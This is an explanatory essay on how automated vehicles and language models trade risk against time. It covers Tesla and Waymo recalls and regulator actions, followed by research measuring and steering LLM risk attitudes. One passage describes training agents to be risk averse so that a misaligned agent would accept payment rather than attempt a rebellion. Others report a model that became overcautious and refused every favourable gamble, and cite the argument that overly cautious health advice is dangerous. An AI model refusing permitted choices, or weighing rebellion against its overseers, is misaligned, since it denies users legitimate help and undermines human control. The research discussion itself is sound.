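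A machine with a reckless setting can also have a clean record by luck. A car that runs 10,000 red lights, each with a 1 in 100,000 chance of killing someone, has a 90% chance of killing nobody. But each of those risks is far larger than the federal values would justify. *Five Rules of the Road for Automated Vehicle Success* argues that automated vehicles should avoid reckless driving even if they are good or lucky enough to avoid most crashes.

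A designer's choices are easier to see when a company offers or changes a driving style, or when a regulator objects to one.

### Tesla's rolling stops and driving profiles

From October 2020, Teslas with a test version of the company's driver-assistance software could roll through an all-way stop at up to 5.6 mph. They did so only on roads with low speed limits and when the software detected no moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists nearby. Tesla designed this behaviour deliberately, and drivers could turn it on in the settings. After meetings with NHTSA in early 2022, Tesla recalled almost 54,000 cars and disabled the feature with a software update. The company knew of no crashes caused by the feature.

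The rolling stop is a milder version of the red-light example. If it saves two seconds, the federal values justify an added chance of death of just under 1 in a billion. A car with a perfect view of an empty junction might meet that standard, but one whose cameras sometimes miss a cyclist would not. The absence of crashes couldn't show that the risk was low enough, because that would take more than three billion rolling stops without a death. NHTSA treated the failure to stop as a safety defect without having to estimate how many people it would kill.

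In February 2023, after disabling the feature, Tesla recalled about 363,000 cars, partly because the software could still enter junctions with stop signs without stopping completely.

Tesla also lets owners choose between driving profiles. In October 2025 it introduced one called Mad Max, which drives faster and changes lanes more often than the others. NHTSA said it was seeking information from Tesla and that the person behind the wheel remained responsible. Other people on the road have no say in what each profile does, which Tesla decides, or in which one is used, which the owner decides.

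Crash rates for each profile would help but would be hard to interpret. People who choose Mad Max may also watch the road less carefully, or more carefully because the car frightens them. A fair test would have to assign profiles at random, which would expose bystanders to the riskier one as part of an experiment.

### Waymo's more assertive driving

Waymo changed the driving style of its whole fleet. In late 2025, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that its cars had become noticeably more assertive, and a Waymo manager said the company had needed this to expand in busy San Francisco. Waymo made the decision itself, and no regulator ordered it to reverse the change.

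Assertive driving isn't necessarily more dangerous, because a timid car can block traffic, confuse other drivers or get hit from behind. But Waymo's published crash figures combine the miles from before and after its cars became more assertive, so people outside the company can't measure how the change affected crashes.

Speed is another setting that directly affects risk. In January 2026, a Waymo hit a child who had run into the road from behind a parked vehicle near a school in Southern California. According to *Driverless Cars and Human Error* (Defant, 2026), the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before the impact, and the child reportedly had minor injuries. Waymo said that a human driver would probably have hit the child at a higher speed. NHTSA opened an investigation into the crash (NHTSA, 2026).

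At just under 16 mph, the car would have stopped before reaching the child if it had braked equally hard over the same distance. (The same braking reduces the square of the speed by the same amount, and 17² − 6² is about 15.9².) The lower speed would have added less than two seconds over the last 200 metres. Waymo's comparison with a human driver concerns how well the car reacted, not the speed it chose beforehand. The right speed is easy to pick afterwards, though, and a car can't crawl past every parked vehicle.

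### School buses and construction zones

American drivers must stop for a school bus when its red lights are flashing and its stop arm is out. Waymo's cars repeatedly drove past such buses in Austin and Atlanta. Defant describes a software problem that could make a car slow down or stop and then go while the arm was still out. The software may have misjudged when it could go, as with the Teslas that ran red lights, even though the car would look impatient to a bystander.

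Waymo finished installing a correction on 17 November 2025 and issued a formal recall in December. The Independent's *Waymo hits child near California elementary school in latest mishap* reports that Austin's school district had counted 19 violations by early December and 24 by mid-January. In November 2026, NHTSA began examining whether the recall had worked. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* says that most of the reported incidents happened after the correction was supposed to be in place.

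Defant argues that a software update can correct thousands of cars at once, whereas a human driver who passes a school bus may never learn. This is an advantage, but an update can also leave thousands of cars with the same fault. Waymo mentioned no collisions in its recall filing, but this is only weak evidence that the behaviour was safe, because even 24 incidents without a collision can't rule out a collision risk of up to 12% per incident.

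Construction zones caused similar trouble. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses self-driving cars, restricted Waymo after its cars entered freeway construction zones in May 2026. Waymo also recalled 3,871 vehicles over 13 such incidents, none of which involved a crash or an injury. Then three more of its cars entered a closed section of Route 101 near Burlingame, and another tried to pass police vehicles that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280.

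On 11 November, the California DMV barred Waymo from the state's freeways, finding that its cars posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). Waymo then stopped freeway rides in the rest of the country. Its cars had used freeways in five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). They continued to carry passengers on ordinary streets.

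Waymo couldn't answer the DMV with its 82% figure, because that figure leaves out freeways. A good average on city streets would also do little to reassure someone repairing a freeway. The DMV stopped the cars only where the danger was, which is more sensible than judging the whole service by one number. Some passengers presumably switched to human drivers, so the order may not have reduced total harm, but it did protect workers who had no say in whether a robotaxi drove past them.

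According to Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026), the restriction lasts until Waymo shows that it has taken effective corrective action. The earlier correction failed within six months. The order doesn't set a maximum probability of entering a construction zone, so the DMV will have to decide how many miles without an incident are enough.

### What companies publish about release decisions

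Waymo decides whether its cars are safe enough before releasing each new version, and says its crash comparison isn't meant to establish this. It makes the decision through a safety case whose main goal is the "absence of unreasonable risk". Its engineers list possible hazards, set criteria for accepting each one, and check the evidence against those criteria. To judge how well the software avoids collisions, they compare it with a model of a sober driver who is already looking at the danger. This is a stricter standard than the average driver, but it covers only how the car responds to a conflict.

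Waymo has published papers on these methods, but not the full set of thresholds or the results for each release. Outsiders therefore can't calculate the death cost or the accepted probability that a release implies. IIHS found that no other company published its driverless mileage, so researchers couldn't calculate even crash rates for those companies.

Public statements about safety are no substitute for deployment records. *More On Robotaxis* (2026), a blog post, quotes Elon Musk as saying that Tesla is expanding its robotaxi service as fast as possible "while trying to ensure that we do not harm anyone". Waymo has called safety its highest priority. Koopman's *Safety Is Not Their First Priority* argues that safety is not a company's first priority and should not be, and that repeating the slogan after every incident makes people trust the industry less.

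Bauranov (2026), in *Crash Course for Robotaxis*, wants operators to share information about failures as airlines do, so that one company's accident leads to changes at all of them. Sharing would help most with mistakes that another company's software might also make, such as misreading a school bus's stop arm. Companies have more reason to hide how they trade time against danger, since the penalty their software assigns to a death, if published, would appear in the first lawsuit after a crash.

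Disclosing the total risk that the software estimated for its own manoeuvres would be less awkward. Waymo's cars have about 67 injury crashes per 100 million miles. If the software's estimates for those miles added up to 60 crashes, its designers would have accepted most of the risk in advance and could reduce it by making the cars more cautious. If the estimates added up to 5, most of the crashes would come from dangers the software had missed, and the company would do better to improve its sensors and predictions.

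## Experiments on language models that choose under risk

A language model's attitude to risk comes from the huge amounts of text its developers first train it on, the examples and ratings of good behaviour they train it on next, and the written instructions added by whoever deploys it. Nobody sets an explicit penalty for a death, so even the developers have to measure the model's attitude to risk. Suppose a model runs a pharmacy's deliveries and has to decide whether to send a courier out on icy roads. It will accept some probability of a death, but no engineer can look that probability up in a table of penalties.

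Most published experiments use gambles for money. A few use other stakes, including lives, but none measures how much risk of death a model accepts in order to save time or money.

### Ten choices about small sums

Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can Risk-taking AI-Assistants suitably represent entities*, gave ten models a standard test from experimental economics. The test has ten choices between a safe option, which pays $2.00 or $1.60, and a risky one, which pays $3.85 or $0.10. The chance of the higher payment is 10% in the first choice and rises by ten percentage points each time. The safe option pays more on average in the first four choices, so a risk-neutral model picks it four times and then switches. Most people switch later. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* cites the original experiments from 2002, in which 56% to 81% of participants were risk averse.

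Many of the models switched at or near the risk-neutral point, and GPT explained its choice by comparing the average payments. Mazyaki and colleagues report the choices but don't fit a coefficient of risk aversion to them.

The researchers also told each model to be either a cautious person who avoids risk or an adventurous one who loves it. Eight of the ten models changed their choices substantially. A small Llama model barely reacted, and DeepSeek-chat took more risks when told to avoid them. The researchers scored each model by the distance between its two sets of answers. This is a poor measure of obedience, because a model that moves the wrong way can still score well.

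Other models were less risk neutral. In *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?* (2025), GPT-4o and o1-mini were more risk averse than human participants in lottery games. Both models matched the human answers less closely in Chinese than in English, even though Chinese was closer to the participants' everyday language.

### Coin flips and newer models

*Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026) tested nine more recent models. In the basic version of the test, a model chooses between a 50% chance of 20 tokens, which have no stated value, and a sure amount between 5 and 15 tokens. The researchers look for the sure amount that the model treats as equal to the gamble. Their method gives about 9.5 rather than 10 for a risk-neutral model, because the sure amounts go up in whole tokens.

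OpenAI's full-size models moved steadily towards risk neutrality, from 7.6 for GPT-4.1 to 9.3 for GPT-5.1 and 9.5 for GPT-5.6. Mikaelson and colleagues think newer models increasingly just calculate the expected value. Older models were closer to neutral when they could see all the sure amounts together or explain their reasoning first, both of which make the calculation easier.

A model that calculates also gives the same answer however the question is worded. GPT-5.6, Grok 4.6 and Gemini 3.8 Flash hardly changed their answers across dozens of rewordings. Claude Opus 5 was much less stable, although this contradicts one sentence in the paper. Its indifference point moved by about 1.5 tokens depending on whether the sure amounts appeared together or one at a time.

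The results also depended on who would receive the tokens.

| Model | For itself | For a person | For another AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 9.1 | 8.0 | 9.5 |
| Kimi K3 | 9.6 | 7.8 | 9.2 |
| GLM-5.2 | 9.5 | 8.3 | 9.6 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 10.4 | 9.6 | 9.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.5 |

Gemini was also more cautious for a person. The other three models, like GPT-5.6, made no meaningful distinction.

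Several models became more cautious as the sums grew. Claude Sonnet 5 would accept a guaranteed payment about 10% below a gamble's average payoff when that average was $10, and 24% below it when the average was $10 million. GPT-5.6 was risk-neutral with small sums but would accept about 8% less than the average with large ones. Tests that use only small sums would therefore underestimate how cautious these models are with large ones.

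Mikaelson and colleagues then wrote 13 realistic scenarios, one of them medical. Opus 5 was strongly risk averse in six. GPT-5.6 and Gemini were strongly risk averse only in the one about a teachers' pension fund, so medical stakes alone didn't make them much more cautious. Every scenario still used 50% chances, and the researchers say that very unlikely extreme outcomes need separate study.

### Changing a model's attitude

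Instructions are the simplest way to change how much risk a model takes, but they are imprecise. In *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs*, Wang, Li and Chen (2025) gave six small models a 13-question test of financial risk tolerance. One Qwen model scored 22.7 with neutral instructions, 44.6 with aggressive ones and 15.9 with cautious ones. The scores moved in the intended direction, but a designer who wanted a particular degree of risk aversion would have to find the right wording by trial and error.

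Showing the models up to 40 examples of the desired choices didn't help, but further training did. Wang and colleagues chose a formula for how much each sum of money is worth, generated choices from it, and trained the models to prefer those choices. With the better of their two training methods, the models' choices matched the formula in about 85% to 98% of new gambles.

Researchers can also change a model's behaviour while it runs. In *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models*, Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2025) had Google's Gemma-2-9B make 3,000 choices between gambles that paid $0, $50 or $100. From these choices, they found a pattern in the model's internal activity that correlated with how strongly it preferred a gamble. Adding the pattern made the model take more risks, and subtracting it made the model more cautious. The same method changed how risky the model rated real events,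 such as forging a signature. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) instead trains a model to accept a risk level as an input, which an operator can adjust.

In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) train models to behave as if a description of a risk-averse attitude were always in their prompt. They want AI agents to be risk averse about money and computing power, because an agent with bad goals might then accept a modest payment for cooperating rather than gamble on a rebellion. Their target is an exponential utility curve on which each further dollar lost is about 1% worse than the one before, so an agent that follows it values a 50% chance of $100 at $38. Statements such as "I am risk-averse" worked better than step-by-step procedures. But the largest Gemma model became too cautious and refused every favourable gamble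 in a test of choices close to the point of indifference.

### From money to deaths

The evidence that such training carries over from money to physical danger is weak. After Wang and colleagues trained their models on money gambles, the models' answers changed a lot on financial risks but much less on health and safety. When Dhoot and colleagues tested gambles with stakes other than dollars, the attitude trained into the Gemma models carried over strongly to hours of computing time but more weakly to lives saved.

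There is no good reason to expect a measure of risk aversion fitted to money gambles to work for small chances of death. Those gambles contain no deaths, so two models could give identical answers about money even if one gave a death a thousand times as much weight as the other did.

The same answer to a coin flip can also come from different attitudes. Suppose a model finds 5 sure tokens as good as a 50% chance of 20. It might value tokens in proportion to the square root of the total, so that each extra token is worth less to it. It might instead use CVaR over the worst two-thirds of cases, or Buchak's rule with *r*(*p*) = *p*², which both also give exactly 5. If the model also used the federal values for time and life at the red light, the square-root valuation would leave its accepted probability at 27 in a billion, while CVaR would lower it to 18 and Buchak's rule to 13.

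Copying a fitted number directly can cause a much larger error. If a designer applied the exponential curve from Dhoot and colleagues to the red light and entered a death as a loss of $13.7 million, the highest probability of death the car would accept would have about 59,500 zeros after the decimal point, so the car would never go. Dhoot and colleagues don't suggest using the curve this way, but the result shows that a sensible answer about $100 is a poor guide to decisions that risk a death.

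Some models may not respond properly to probabilities. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) used a gambling task in which players decide how much to bet at different odds. People bet about a quarter of their points when the odds were barely in their favour, whereas DeepSeek and one of the GPT models bet around 90% whatever the odds. For some models, no standard formula describes their choices well. The best formula Wang and colleagues found for a small DeepSeek model predicted 60% of its choices between two options, when guessing would get about half right.

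Mentioning a disaster may also make a model switch from weighing risks to following a rule. In some of Mikaelson and colleagues' scenarios, a low result triggered a stated consequence, such as the closure of a bridge. Several models were cautious in these scenarios and hardly changed their answers when the wording changed. The researchers tentatively suggest that the models treated the threshold as one they must never cross. A model that treated deaths this way would have something like a risk limit, which coin flips for tokens would not reveal.

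Researchers could test this with the icy road. They could vary the courier's chance of dying from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10 billion, vary how late the medicine would arrive, and record where the model stops sending the courier. Thousands of repetitions would cost little. Emergency triage, the subject of *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (2026), would be another suitable setting. But even a clear result would only show what the model does when it is given the probability, whereas in actual use it would have to detect the ice and estimate the danger itself.

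### Fitting an agent to its user

In *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán distinguish proxy agents, which copy their user's attitude to risk, from off-the-shelf tools, which users pick from a menu and whose attitudes to risk are chosen by developers. Two people may like a popular restaurant equally and agree that they have a 50% chance of getting a table, yet only one of them wants to risk it. An assistant that books dinner for both has to know which of them is willing to take the risk.

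A language model could learn how risk averse its users are by watching what they do, asking them to describe themselves, or asking them to choose between gambles. These methods often give different results. People who choose between imaginary gambles underestimate how cautious they would be with real money, especially when the sums are large. They also seem more risk averse when selling a lottery ticket than when buying one. Different tests even rank people differently by how cautious they are.

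Self-reports are also flawed, because people forget what they did and like to look good. Observed behaviour shows what a person did, but not which alternatives they noticed. Someone who always books the early flight may hate being late or may never have looked at other flights.

Clatterbuck and her co-authors trust broad self-reports more than choices between imaginary gambles. In a survey of about 22,000 Germans, one question about general willingness to take risks predicted behaviour fairly well. They would ask users to rate their own willingness from 0 to 10, then use the ratings to sort them into five groups. The travel assistant for the most cautious group would get them to the airport six hours before an international flight, while the one for the boldest group would allow one hour. Each assistant could then learn from feedback, but only within its own field, because someone who is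 relaxed about flights may be very careful about their health.

Later experiments support parts of this. Cautious instructions moved most models in the right direction, but Wang and colleagues' small models learned nothing useful from 40 examples of someone's choices. Training on money choices had only a weak effect on health answers, which is a good reason to keep the fields separate. Mikaelson and colleagues, including Clatterbuck, also found that some models don't act as proxies by default. GPT-5.6, for example, gambled with a person's tokens exactly as it did with its own. Models that were more cautious when choosing for a person were guessing what people in general want, which may be wrong for a particular user.

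*Position* (2025), a paper about health advice, objects to giving AI companies people's mental health, criminal and financial records to personalise safety. Asking people a single question, answered on a scale from 0 to 10, mostly avoids that problem.

### Limits set by developers

The 2024 report describes seven degrees of developer control, from an agent that copies its user completely to one fixed attitude for everyone. It leans towards letting users choose from a menu of attitudes, partly because some users would choose reckless agents if they had full control. It recommends that developers test each option and publish its record, as pension providers do for their funds. A travel assistant's record could include how many flights its users missed and how long they waited at airports. This works well for common outcomes such as missed flights, but deaths are too rare to measure well this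 way.

A user's caution can also endanger other people. In one of the report's examples, a passenger is very averse to the risk of being late, so the car drives 30 mph over the speed limit to be sure of arriving on time. Asking the passenger for a number from 0 to 10 would make this worse. Developers therefore need to set the acceptable risk to other people separately, and Thoma's argument about repeated choices applies to that setting. The report gives no figure for it. According to the report, what counts as reckless depends on the stakes and the field.

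The report shares Thoma's objection that Buchak's cautious default can leave people worse off. The objection has little force at the red light, where the gain is a minute and the possible loss is someone else's life, but it matters much more in medicine. *Position* argues that overly cautious health answers are unethical and dangerous. At the 2025 US road death rate, a ten-mile round trip to hospital carries about a 1 in 9 million chance of a fatal crash, so sending people whose chance of benefiting is smaller than that could kill more people than it saves.

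Asking the user to approve each risky step doesn't relieve developers of responsibility either. The report discusses the self-driving Uber that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Uber had disabled an automatic braking system, and the car alerted its safety driver 0.2 seconds before the impact. Prosecutors charged only the driver. An agent that asks a busy pharmacist to approve a delivery on icy roads would repeat Uber's mistake if it left out the danger to the courier or gave the pharmacist no time to think.
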